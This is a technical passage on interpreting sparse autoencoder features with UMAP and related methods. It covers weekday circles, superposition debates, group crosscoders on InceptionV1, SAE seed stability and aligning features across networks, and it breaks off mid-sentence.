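where $\mathbf{u}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Put them in a dictionary of 24,576 features, the size of those for GPT-2 Small, and let their closest outside neighbours have cosines of about 0.12 with them. With n_neighbors at 15, each day links to the six other days and to eight unrelated features.

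| | One day apart | Two days apart | Three days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle around the ring | 51° | 103° | 154° |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Link weight in each direction | 1 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Combined link weight | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Target similarity on the map | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The last row uses Damrich and Hamprecht's formula for the target similarities that the layout actually optimizes toward. UMAP should place the seven days close together, since each has strong links to all the others. But Monday's target similarity to Thursday is almost the same as to Tuesday, so the optimization does little to keep the days in order. Random repulsion and the eight outside links could easily flatten the ring or fold it over.

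A smaller n_neighbors keeps more of the order but can split the ring. With n_neighbors set to 3, each day links only to the days before and after it, and the graph is a closed loop. The loop breaks if a "weekend" feature is added between Saturday and Sunday and the Friday–Saturday and Sunday–Monday gaps are each widened to slightly more than two ordinary gaps. Saturday and Sunday then link to each other and to "weekend", Monday links to Tuesday and Wednesday, and Friday links to Thursday and Wednesday. No link joins the weekend to the working week, so UMAP can draw them as two separate groups.

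UMAP can also show a ring that isn't in the data. Features for temperatures from freezing to hot form a row with two ends. If a researcher maps them alone with a small n_neighbors, UMAP's spectral starting layout bends the row into a horseshoe, because the layout's second coordinate is roughly the square of its first. If UMAP then pulls the ends together, the horseshoe becomes a ring.

PCA on the seven weekday vectors would produce a regular heptagon, because subtracting their average removes $\mathbf{u}$ and leaves only the plane of the ring. A researcher can also work without a plot, by subtracting the average and measuring the angles between the resulting vectors. For this ring, the angles are 51°, 103° and 154° for days that are one, two and three apart. If the seven directions were all equally similar, with no order, every angle would be about 100°.

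### Mendel's argument

In 2024, Jake Mendel of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that the superposition hypothesis doesn't explain this kind of arrangement. If superposition were the whole story, someone who knew exactly what every feature means and when it fires, but not its direction, could choose nearly perpendicular directions at random and build an activation space that worked just as well. Mendel thinks this copy would be much less useful to the model, because the placement of the directions carries information. The order of the weekdays needs explaining more than their similarity to one another.

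Mendel also pointed to feature splitting and to UMAP maps, which should be "a random mess" if the descriptions contained everything important. The maps alone are weaker evidence, since UMAP also finds structure in random directions. The better evidence is that the structure on real maps often matches what the features mean. Mendel left open whether the answer would be a separate explanation for each shape, an addition to the theory of superposition, or a new theory to replace it, but gave a replacement a substantial probability.

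One of the circle paper's authors agreed in a reply that it is wrong to picture features as independent, nearly perpendicular directions, but was less sure that shapes like the circle are common. The team had looked at plots of 500 clusters from GPT-2 Small and about 2,000 from Mistral 7B, and in Mistral only the days and months seemed clearly interesting. The author said the models or SAEs might have been too small, or PCA plots might hide other shapes. People also find shapes with four or five dimensions much harder to spot than circles in flat plots.

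Another person replied that the cosines between all pairs of features determine the whole arrangement apart from a rotation, so they already contain the order of the days, as the table above illustrates. I think Mendel's point still holds, but more narrowly. We still need to know why the cosines have those values, and a theory that treats overlap only as an unwanted effect of limited space doesn't explain why.

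### How correlated words produce clusters and circles

Prieto and colleagues give one answer, using their network trained on 10,000 common words. If $f_j$ is 1 when word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, the network's estimate for word $i$ is

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The sum is the interference from other words. If words occur independently, this interference is noise, and reconstruction is best when it is small. But "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so a positive inner product between their directions lets "December" help reconstruct "Christmas". When "December" appears alone, the negative bias and the ReLU can suppress the false "Christmas" output.

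The network relies on the other words in the input to reconstruct "Beatles". It does so very badly when "Beatles" is the only word, but accounts for more than half of the word's variance in real text. The other words improved the estimate in 81% of the test samples containing "Beatles".

The circle of months has the same origin. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and PCA on the raw word data already arranges the twelve months in a circle, as does PCA on the network's learned directions. Prieto and colleagues use PCA for the circles and UMAP only for the clusters, with n_neighbors at 15, min_dist at 0.01 and the cosine metric.

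They also trained a network on 12 artificial features with circular correlations, and varied its number of dimensions. With fewer than six, it arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them all perpendicular. UMAP would tend to scatter both the paired and the perpendicular features, so scattered dots could come from a network with a great deal of interference or one with none.

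Tight clusters are not a reliable measure of superposition either, since weight decay restored them in the 800-dimension word network without changing the number of words or dimensions. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights. If each of 10,000 words has a direction of length one, the squared weights add up to 10,000, but they add up to only 800 if the network projects the data onto its 800 main directions. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours shared directions, and words that share directions form clusters.

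Words can also cluster by meaning when the network barely represents them. This happened with words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance, because it had placed them using the words around them. A cluster on a UMAP map is therefore better evidence of which words occur together than of how well the network represents each one.

Some circles form because their coordinates are useful for the network's task, rather than because of how often features occur together in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to do modular addition and another to judge the relative position of pairs of US cities. Every pair of inputs occurred together equally often, yet the first network learned a circle and the second a map of the country. To tell the two causes apart, a researcher has to check whether the features' co-occurrence in the data has the same shape as the learned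 arrangement.

### How SAE features cover a curve

An SAE can describe a curved shape only with straight directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways it can do this. In "capture", a few features span the space containing the shape, and the same few fire at every point on it. In "shattering", each feature covers its own small stretch of the shape. "Dilution" lies in between, with many partly redundant features covering overlapping stretches.

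Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, which they mixed together in 128 dimensions. The SAE shattered the shapes when it could use very few features at once, came closest to capturing them at about four, and diluted them when it could use many.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same experiments, gives the example of temperature, where a feature for cold weather fires at one end of the curve and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other. Each label is accurate for its part of the curve, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the curve exists.

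This matters for UMAP because features that cover the same curve needn't have similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most important features for each of three concepts (days, colours and temperature) and compared five measures of how related the features were. Decoder cosine failed to recover the three groups. The best measures were how often one feature fires when another does and the couplings of an Ising model. This method from physics estimates the direct link between two features after allowing for all the others. A coupling can be strongly negative, which helps in finding features that rarely fire together because they cover different parts of the same curve.

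The author who replied to Mendel reported nearly the reverse. Engels and colleagues had also tried grouping features by how often they fire together and found no interesting clusters, but they found the weekdays when they used decoder cosine similarity. The teams used different models, SAEs and measures, and the newer comparison covers only nine features. Both results could hold if the features that form some shapes have similar directions and those that form other shapes don't. A UMAP map with the cosine metric would then tend to group the features of the first kind of shape and scatter those of the second.

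Bhalla and colleagues also found that the model's output changes smoothly as they move its activation from one day to the next. In the same model, Gupta and colleagues got smooth changes when they intervened at layer 28 but stepwise changes at layer 2, so the smoothness Bhalla and colleagues found at layer 19 may partly reflect how few layers were left to sharpen the difference.

### Structure at three scales

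In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched at three scales for structures other than circles, mostly in SAE dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms, such as the one that "Austria", "Vienna", "Switzerland" and "Bern" would form if the step from country to capital were the same for both pairs. They clustered the differences between pairs of decoder vectors and found mostly noise. The model's own activations at an early layer suggested why. The main direction in the differences there was word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern". The parallelograms became much clearer after they projected out word length and similar distractions. But their method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the known groups of word pairs to choose the projection, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. A fairer test would use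 word pairs that played no part in choosing the projection.

The middle scale has the best baselines. Li and colleagues grouped about 16,000 features by how often they fire within the same 256 tokens of text, without using their directions. One group, or "lobe", fires mainly on code and mathematics. They drew the lobes with t-SNE but tested them in the original space, in two ways:

- They clustered the features again by decoder cosine and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the cosine clusters' labels.
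- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector. It beat the same classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with 16,000 features even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from zero. The lobes are also very broad. Features for code can point in roughly similar directions even if we can't use decoder cosine to identify the three that cover temperature.

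At the largest scale, Li and colleagues compared the whole cloud of features with an isotropic Gaussian, which spreads equally in every direction. The real cloud spreads much further in some directions than in others, and its variance falls roughly as a power of the component's rank. The fall is steepest in the middle of the model, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. The isotropic Gaussian is a weak baseline, because a single component shared by many features would be enough to make the cloud differ from it. To test for clustering, they used a stricter baseline, a Gaussian whose spread matches the real cloud's in each direction. The features were still more clustered than that, especially in the middle layers.

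## InceptionV1: two similarity measures, two pictures

Decoder cosine similarity groups some families of related features and scatters others. If the scattering comes from the measure, UMAP should draw a different map when given a different measure. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) presents two UMAP maps of one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, each based on a different similarity measure. The layer, mixed3b, is the last of five early layers whose neurons researchers had already sorted by hand.

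### Families of rotated features

Many neurons in these layers detect the same shape at different angles. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes ten curve detectors, each for curves facing a particular way. As you rotate a picture of a curve, one detector's activation falls and the next one's rises. Line detectors repeat after half a turn, because a line rotated by 180° is the same line. Mixed3b also has large families of neurons that detect object boundaries, divots (sharp curves that stick out) and fur that parts in a particular direction.

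The curve family also appears among SAE features. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers and found additional curve detectors at angles that no neuron covered. The researchers who sorted the neurons into families called the families ad hoc and suspected that only some were real groups, so they are a rough standard for judging a map.

### One dictionary for 32 versions of an image

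A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that reconstructs several activation vectors at once. Researchers first used crosscoders to match features across layers or models. Gorton's group crosscoder instead reconstructs one layer's responses to transformed copies of the same image. There are 32 versions: 16 rotations, 22.5° apart, and their mirror images. (In mathematics, these transformations form a "group".)

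For an image $I$ and a transformation $g$, let $\mathbf{a}(gI)$ be the activation vector at one spot, which Gorton tracks as the picture turns. The crosscoder has to reconstruct all 32 vectors, joined end to end:

$$\mathbf{x} = [\mathbf{a}(g_1I),\ \mathbf{a}(g_2I),\ \dots,\ \mathbf{a}(g_{32}I)].$$

The encoder receives only the response to the original image, so the decoder has to predict the other 31 responses from that. Each feature's decoder vector has 32 blocks, one per transformation. Each block has 480 numbers, the size of an activation vector in mixed3b, so the whole decoder vector has 15,360.

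For a feature that fires on a curve facing up, the first block is the direction the layer uses for that curve, the next block is the direction for the same curve turned by 22.5°, and so on around the circle. Gorton compared the blocks within single features and found that a curve feature's blocks match only after a full turn, while a line feature's also match after half a turn. This result doesn't depend on UMAP, and it agrees with what Olah and colleagues found in neurons.

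### Comparing features after turning them

Two features for the same curve at different angles have the same blocks in a different order. Gorton's similarity measure tries every reordering and keeps the best match:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\ \cos\big(\mathbf{f}_i,\ g(\mathbf{f}_j)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the full decoder vector of feature $i$, and $g(\mathbf{f}_j)$ is that of feature $j$ with its blocks rearranged to match the transformation $g$.

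As a small example with only quarter turns, suppose the layer represents curves facing up, left, down and right by four perpendicular directions, $\mathbf{p}_1$ to $\mathbf{p}_4$.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for curves facing up | $\mathbf{p}_1$ | $\mathbf{p}_2$ | $\mathbf{p}_3$ | $\mathbf{p}_4$ |
| Feature for curves facing left | $\mathbf{p}_2$ | $\mathbf{p}_3$ | $\mathbf{p}_4$ | $\mathbf{p}_1$ |
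| The "left" feature, shifted by one block | $\mathbf{p}_1$ | $\mathbf{p}_2$ | $\mathbf{p}_3$ | $\mathbf{p}_4$ |

The ordinary cosine between the two features is 0, so they don't interfere, but $S$ is 1. A high $S$ means that one feature is a rotated or flipped version of the other, whether or not their directions overlap. A tight cluster on a map made with $S$ is therefore no evidence of close superposition.

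The paper's recipe for a mirror flip seems to contain an error. It swaps the rotation blocks with the mirror-image blocks and then reverses the order of one set. Two flips should restore the original order, but applying this recipe twice doesn't. Reversing both sets would restore it. If Gorton's code follows the recipe, $S$ could be too low for shapes such as spirals, whose mirror images are not rotated copies. Curves and lines shouldn't be affected, because rotation alone can align them.

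### The two maps

Gorton used UMAP with this measure to place the crosscoder's features in four dimensions, then ran UMAP again on those positions to reduce them to two. The map has distinct clusters that largely match the known families. Some clusters also have an internal order. For example, the features in the divots and corners cluster range from angular to curved.

For comparison, Gorton trained an ordinary SAE on all of mixed3b and mapped its decoder vectors in the same two stages, using cosine similarity. This map shows meaningful structure within families such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families are much less obvious.

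Gorton judged the maps by eye. The precision score of van der Hoorn and colleagues, using the hand-sorted families as labels, would measure the difference between the maps.

Both maps also have a weakness in the second stage, which uses the cosine metric on the four-dimensional positions. Cosine distance depends on the location of the origin, which is arbitrary in that space. Clusters at $(2,0,0,0)$ and $(8,0,0,0)$ are six units apart, but their cosine distance is 0, so the second stage would probably merge them. Gorton chose cosine to preserve high-dimensional structure, but Euclidean distance would be safer here. Both maps went through this step, so it probably doesn't explain the contrast between them, though it could have merged or split individual clusters in either.

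### How cosine can blur separate families

Ordinary cosine can blur families even if the network keeps them completely separate. Suppose a layer has four families (curves, boundaries, divots and fur), each with features at 16 angles, and every feature has the decoder vector

$$\mathbf{d} = \sqrt{0.2}\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{family}} + \sqrt{0.4}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{angle}} + \sqrt{0.4}\,\mathbf{w},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is unique to the feature and all the components are perpendicular unit vectors. Features at the same angle might share a component because they respond to similar edges. Set n_neighbors to 15, which gives each feature 14 links, and assume that the rest of the dictionary is further away.

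| Relation to a given feature | Cosine | Links under cosine | Weight of each link | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other family, same angle | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Same family, other angle | 0.2 | 11 | 0.08 | 1 |

With cosine, each feature's strongest links go to the three other families, so UMAP could easily draw all four as one blurred mass. With $S$, all 14 links stay within the family. The network is the same in both cases, and every feature can be monosemantic, so blurred boundaries on the SAE map don't show that InceptionV1 mixes its families.

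These numbers are invented. A researcher could check whether mixed3b resembles the example just by computing the cosines between curve features at different angles and between curve and boundary features at the same angle.

The choice of transformations also determines which families $S$ can group. Olah and colleagues describe detectors that differ only in hue, such as those for one colour surrounded by its opposite. Rotations and flips can't turn one hue into another, so $S$ has no special way to group these detectors. Gorton suggests adding hue changes to the transformation group.

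### The measure or the dictionary?

The two maps also come from different dictionaries, so the similarity measure may not be the reason they look different. Gorton's recipe for an ordinary SAE on this layer uses about 500 passes over the data and a sparsity penalty of $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$, while the group crosscoder was trained with one pass and a penalty of $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

The gap in sparsity pressure is probably larger than it appears from these figures. If a crosscoder feature has 32 blocks of equal length, the error term is about 32 times as large as an SAE's. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the decoder vector, which grows by a factor of only $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$. Allowing for this, and assuming that Gorton scaled the activations in the same way, the crosscoder's pressure towards sparsity is about 66 times weaker.

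There is some evidence that ordinary SAEs struggle with symmetric data. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a narrow SAE trained on such data learns features that don't line up with the true ones, and a wider SAE learns directions that overlap heavily. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* examined an SAE with 7,680 features trained on mixed3b itself, and found that a meaningful fraction of the features had a nearest neighbour with a very high cosine, possibly because the two were duplicates. Duplicates would use up links that could otherwise hold a family together, but they seem more likely to break a family into pieces than to blur its boundary with another family.

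The difference in sparsity should have the opposite effect. In the SAE study, Gorton found a "double curve" feature that responds to curves at two very different angles. As the sparsity penalty increased, this feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened. The crosscoder's low penalty should therefore favour mixed features, yet its map has the clearer families. This is indirect evidence that the similarity measure, or the extra information in the 32 blocks, matters more than the training settings.

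A researcher could test this directly, without any new training, by mapping the crosscoder's features again using only the block for the untransformed image and ordinary cosine. If the families blur, the crosscoder's choice of features can't be what separated them, but if they stay clear, that choice is the better explanation. Mapping all 32 blocks in a fixed order, without searching for the best rearrangement, would show how much the extra blocks contribute by themselves.

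The reverse test would apply $S$ to the ordinary SAE. One way is to keep its encoder fixed and fit a separate decoder for each of the 32 transformations, which gives every SAE feature a set of blocks. Before developing the group crosscoder, Gorton worked on a related approach that records each SAE feature's activations on transformed copies of many images and compares the resulting lists after rearranging them. Gorton published no results from it and notes that the lists become very long.

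### Maps from activations and effects

Other researchers have applied UMAP to different information about SAE features. Hoang and colleagues used each feature's effects on a language model's output, while *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) used each feature's activations in a transformer trained on brain recordings.

Changing the measure had a striking effect in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, where UMAP had drawn the decoder vectors of two gene-activity models as shapeless clouds. The study also linked features that fire together more often than chance, using pointwise mutual information:

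$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

A value of 1 means that two features fire together twice as often as they would if independent. In Geneformer, one of the two models, a clustering algorithm found 6 to 12 groups per layer, with themes such as the cell cycle and immune signalling. In a drawing of this network, each group occupies its own region.

The drawing is weaker evidence than it looks. It uses a force-directed layout instead of UMAP, so both the layout method and the similarity measure changed. It also includes only the links *within* groups. With nothing to pull different groups together, the layout would separate them even if many links between them existed. Running UMAP on the mutual information for all pairs would give a fairer comparison.

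A calculation gives better evidence that the two measures disagree. The average decoder cosine was only 0.075 standard deviations higher for pairs in the same group than for pairs in different groups. If the distributions are roughly normal, a random pair from the same group would have a higher cosine than a random pair from different groups only about 52% of the time.

Clustering by decoder cosine also missed families of GPT-2 Small features for punctuation, scripts and code templates. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) found these families in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* by clustering features according to which tokens occur together near their strong activations. They tested this on a small synthetic text collection and regard their method as a complement to the others.

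Co-activation isn't a general replacement for cosine, though. Curves facing opposite ways seldom appear at the same spot in an image, so their detectors rarely fire together, and a co-activation map could scatter the family that $S$ brings together. Bhalla and colleagues point out that it can also join unrelated concepts that occur in the same texts. Activation measures also don't all work equally well. In their comparison of nine features, the correlation between activation strengths did no better than decoder cosine.

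Comparing effects on the output has a similar limitation. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the later layers act linearly, through a fixed matrix $J$, the similarity between two features' effects is

$$s_{\text{effect}} = \rho_{\text{act}} \cdot \cos(J\mathbf{d}_i,\ J\mathbf{d}_j),$$

where $\rho_{\text{act}}$ is the similarity of their activations. Two curve detectors that never fire together score 0 on this measure, even if later layers use them in exactly the same way.

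The choice of measure matters least for pairs of features with similar directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* found that decoder and activation similarity largely agree on such pairs. If a feature has no such close neighbour, changing the measure can completely change its list of neighbours.

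## How much two maps differ when the training data do not

Two maps can differ even when the networks were trained on the same data, because every step from the network to the picture involves random choices. If two networks trained on different data give maps with different clusters, the cause may therefore be the data or these random choices.

### Four causes of difference

| What changes | How to measure its effect |
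|---|---|
| Layout seed | Map the same dictionary again with a new UMAP seed |
| SAE seed | Train another SAE on the same network and text |
| Network seed | Retrain the network on the same data, then train an SAE on it |
| Training data | Retrain the network on other data, and compare the result with the row above |

The effects accumulate down the table, since a retrained network also needs a new SAE and a new layout. Comparing dictionaries in the original space removes the effect of the layout seed. "Training data" can mean the text that trained the network or the text that trained the SAE. If a researcher trains each SAE on its own network's training text, both change.

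### Another seed for the SAE

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random starting weights.

An SAE's features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired the features of the two SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, and ran it separately on the encoder and decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both runs and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46°.

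Only 42% of the features were shared. When the researchers trained seven more SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its assigned partner in another SAE responded to single characters inside longer words.

The shared fraction fell as the SAEs grew larger or used more features at once, and rose with longer training. It was 30% for SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activation had a higher shared fraction than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

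In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several features share a match.

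They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared types of SAE:

| SAE type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

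In this table, the SAEs that reconstruct the activations more accurately are also less repeatable. More training didn't eliminate the instability in TopK, whose unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Although the individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, as a group they spanned much the same subspace each time. For example, one SAE might cover a plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can rebuild any point in the plane using at most two active features. But the highest cosine between the two sets is 0.5, so no feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7.

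In this example, the three directions within each SAE have cosines of −0.5 with one another, so if each SAE were mapped separately, UMAP would link them to unrelated features and probably scatter them. On a joint map, each direction has two close neighbours from the other SAE, so the six dots would probably form a group.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) measured how often features matched by direction also have the same effect. Li ablated a feature in one SAE of a vision model, then separately ablated its match in an SAE trained with another seed. A match passed if the squared difference between the two changes in the model's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matches passed across three settings, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

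Li also gives a formula for the same error at the layer where the SAEs were trained:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall sizes. For any $r$, the error is at least $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so it can be as low as 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold, has an error of at least 0.51 even if the two features fire identically, so that threshold is much too low for swapping one feature for the other. On the first set of test images, applying the 0.25 limit to this formula predicted whether a match would pass at the output, with an error rate of at most 1.3% in any setting.

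### Another seed for the network

Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer that differed from the first only in its random seeds, and trained an SAE on it. For each of the first SAE's 4,096 features, they found the feature in the second whose activations on the same text correlated best with its own. The median of these best correlations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

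This is good evidence that much of the dictionary doesn't depend on one training run, although the comparison with neurons slightly favours the features. Each feature had 4,096 candidates to match, while each neuron had only 512, and the best match from a larger set tends to be closer. The experiment also changed both the transformer and the SAE. Training a second SAE on the first transformer and measuring the same correlation would show how much of the disagreement came from the transformer.

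The team also compared how each feature affects the model's scores for the next token. These effects agreed much less than the activations did. The two Arabic-script features had an activation correlation of 0.91 but an effect correlation of only 0.23. A pair that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for a journal in citations, had an activation correlation of 0.98 and a negative effect correlation. Both features in this pair strongly raise the score of the full stop that comes next. Their effects on every other token are small and look like noise, but there are so many other tokens that these small effects dominate the correlation.

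To correct for this, the team multiplied each activation by the feature's effect on the token that actually came next. Features that fired together usually agreed well on this measure.

### Each network has its own coordinates

Bricken and colleagues compared activations because cosines between the two networks' decoder vectors would have been meaningless. A network can rotate its activation space and compute exactly the same thing, as long as the later layers undo the rotation. If a later layer computes $V\mathbf{h}$ from the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$, a second network can use $R\mathbf{h}$ and $VR^\top$ instead, where $R$ is a rotation, because

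$$(VR^\top)(R\mathbf{h}) = V\mathbf{h} .$$

Take two features in a two-dimensional layer, and let network B be network A turned by 90°.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic feature | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Base64 feature | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Within each network, the Arabic and base64 features have a cosine of 0.6, so they interfere equally in both networks. But between networks, the two Arabic features have a cosine of 0, as do the two base64 features. A's base64 feature best matches B's *Arabic* feature, with a cosine of 0.8.

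A layer of ReLU neurons can't be rotated freely, because a general rotation changes which values the ReLU sets to zero. But its neurons can still come in any order, which is enough to make cosines between feature directions from different networks useless. If the two layers have different widths, the cosine isn't defined.

A joint map of two networks' decoder vectors would be misleading here. Suppose two 768-dimensional networks are exact rotated copies of each other, and each has a dictionary of 4,096 features. By chance, a feature's highest cosine with any feature in the other network will be about 0.13. If its neighbours in its own network have higher cosines with it than that, UMAP creates almost no links between the networks and draws them as two separate groups. A reader might conclude that the networks have nothing in common, even though they compute the same function.

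Separate maps avoid this error because UMAP uses only the cosines within each dictionary, which a rotation doesn't change. But someone still has to work out which dots correspond.

Fine-tuned copies of one network are easier to compare than separately trained networks, because they start with the same coordinates and fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly. But some directions may still turn while others stay in place, and how far they turn differs between layers. If a separate SAE is trained on each copy, two features may fail to match because fine-tuning changed the network or because the SAEs used different random seeds.

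Starting both SAEs from the same seed doesn't fully solve this, because it can create agreement that another seed wouldn't reproduce. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think this probably contributed to earlier reports that features match well between adjacent layers.

### Matching features on shared text

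The most direct way to compare two networks has four steps:

1. Run the same text through both networks.
2. Record every feature's activation on every token.
3. Compute the correlation between each feature in one network and each feature in the other.
4. Pair the features off, and compare the quality of the matches with that for two networks trained on the same data.

The method assumes that both networks divide the text into the same tokens, and that the text contains what the features respond to. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used about 30,000 tokens to match features between two Pythia models. A feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about three times in that sample, too few for a reliable correlation.

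The measured distance between SAEs can also depend on the text used to compare them. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five SAEs of a tiny language model trained on children's stories and found that the SAEs were 2.6% further apart on stories about family than on stories about animals. This small effect did not appear consistently in three larger models.

They also found that matches can be uneven. Their method allowed each feature's share of the total squared activation to be split among several partners, rather than requiring one-to-one pairs. For one feature that represents words such as "mom" and "dad", 98.75% of its share went to a single feature in another SAE, but this made up only 55% of the other feature's share. A one-to-one match would have hidden that the second feature also does something else.

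After pairing the features, Lan and colleagues compared the geometry of the two sets using two measures that rotation doesn't affect. SVCCA finds linear transformations of the two sets that make the paired features correlate as strongly as possible. RSA correlates the distances between all pairs of features in one network with the distances between the corresponding pairs in the other. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70 and RSA gave 0.195. Random pairings gave 0.009 for SVCCA and less than 0.001 for RSA.

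The RSA score better indicates whether two maps should look alike, because UMAP also works from distances within each network. SVCCA can stretch the space as well as rotate it, which changes the angles between features and therefore their interference. But RSA covers all distances, so the nearest neighbours could agree more than the score of 0.195 indicates. Both scores also overstate the similarity, because Lan and colleagues dropped features for punctuation and similar tokens, pairs with no top keyword in common, and features that shared a partner, typically keeping about 20% of the pairs.

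A researcher can also draw a joint map from the activations. Each feature is represented by a list of its activations on the shared text. Both networks' lists have one entry per token, so UMAP can place them in one picture using cosine distance. In the rotation example, the two Arabic features would appear at the same point. But this map shows which features fire together, not their directions or interference. Rare features are also a problem. Two features that never fire on the same token have a distance of exactly 1, so a feature that overlaps with few others gets most of its neighbours by an arbitrary choice among those tied at that distance.

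### Aligning the coordinates or the layouts

If two layers have the same width, one can try to undo the rotation before comparing decoder vectors. Put the two networks' activation vectors for the same tokens into matrices $X_A$ and $X_B$, with one row per token, and find the rotation that minimises

$$\|X_A - X_B R\|^2 .$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of $X_B^\top X_A$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, then $R = UV^\top$ (which may include a reflection). Applying $R$ to network B's decoder vectors puts them in network A's coordinates, so cosines between the two networks' vectors become meaningful.

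The method assumes that the networks differ by little more than a rotation. The directions with the most variance dominate the fit, so rare features may stay misaligned even when the overall error is small. One should therefore fit $R$ on half the text and measure the error on the other half. A general linear map would fit better than a rotation, but it would change the cosines within network B, which a study of superposition needs to preserve.

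Another option is to align the maps using AlignedUMAP, which is part of the UMAP software and lays out several datasets together. It builds a separate neighbour graph for each dataset, so the coordinate problem doesn't arise. The researcher supplies a list of matching points, and the layout pulls each matched pair towards the same position on the two maps.

Pulling matched features together across the two maps makes the maps much easier to compare by eye, but the matches have to be found separately, and wrong ones pull unrelated features together. The pull also creates some of the resemblance between the maps, so that resemblance isn't evidence that the networks are alike. Repeating the layout with shuffled matches would show how much resemblance the pull creates by itself.

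### One dictionary for both networks

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used one to compare Gemma 2 2B before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. The crosscoder reads both models' activation vectors for the same token and computes a single activation $f_j$ for each feature. It then rebuilds the two vectors with different decoder vectors:

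$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} .$$

If a feature matters only to the chat model, its base decoder vector should shrink to zero. The usual score is

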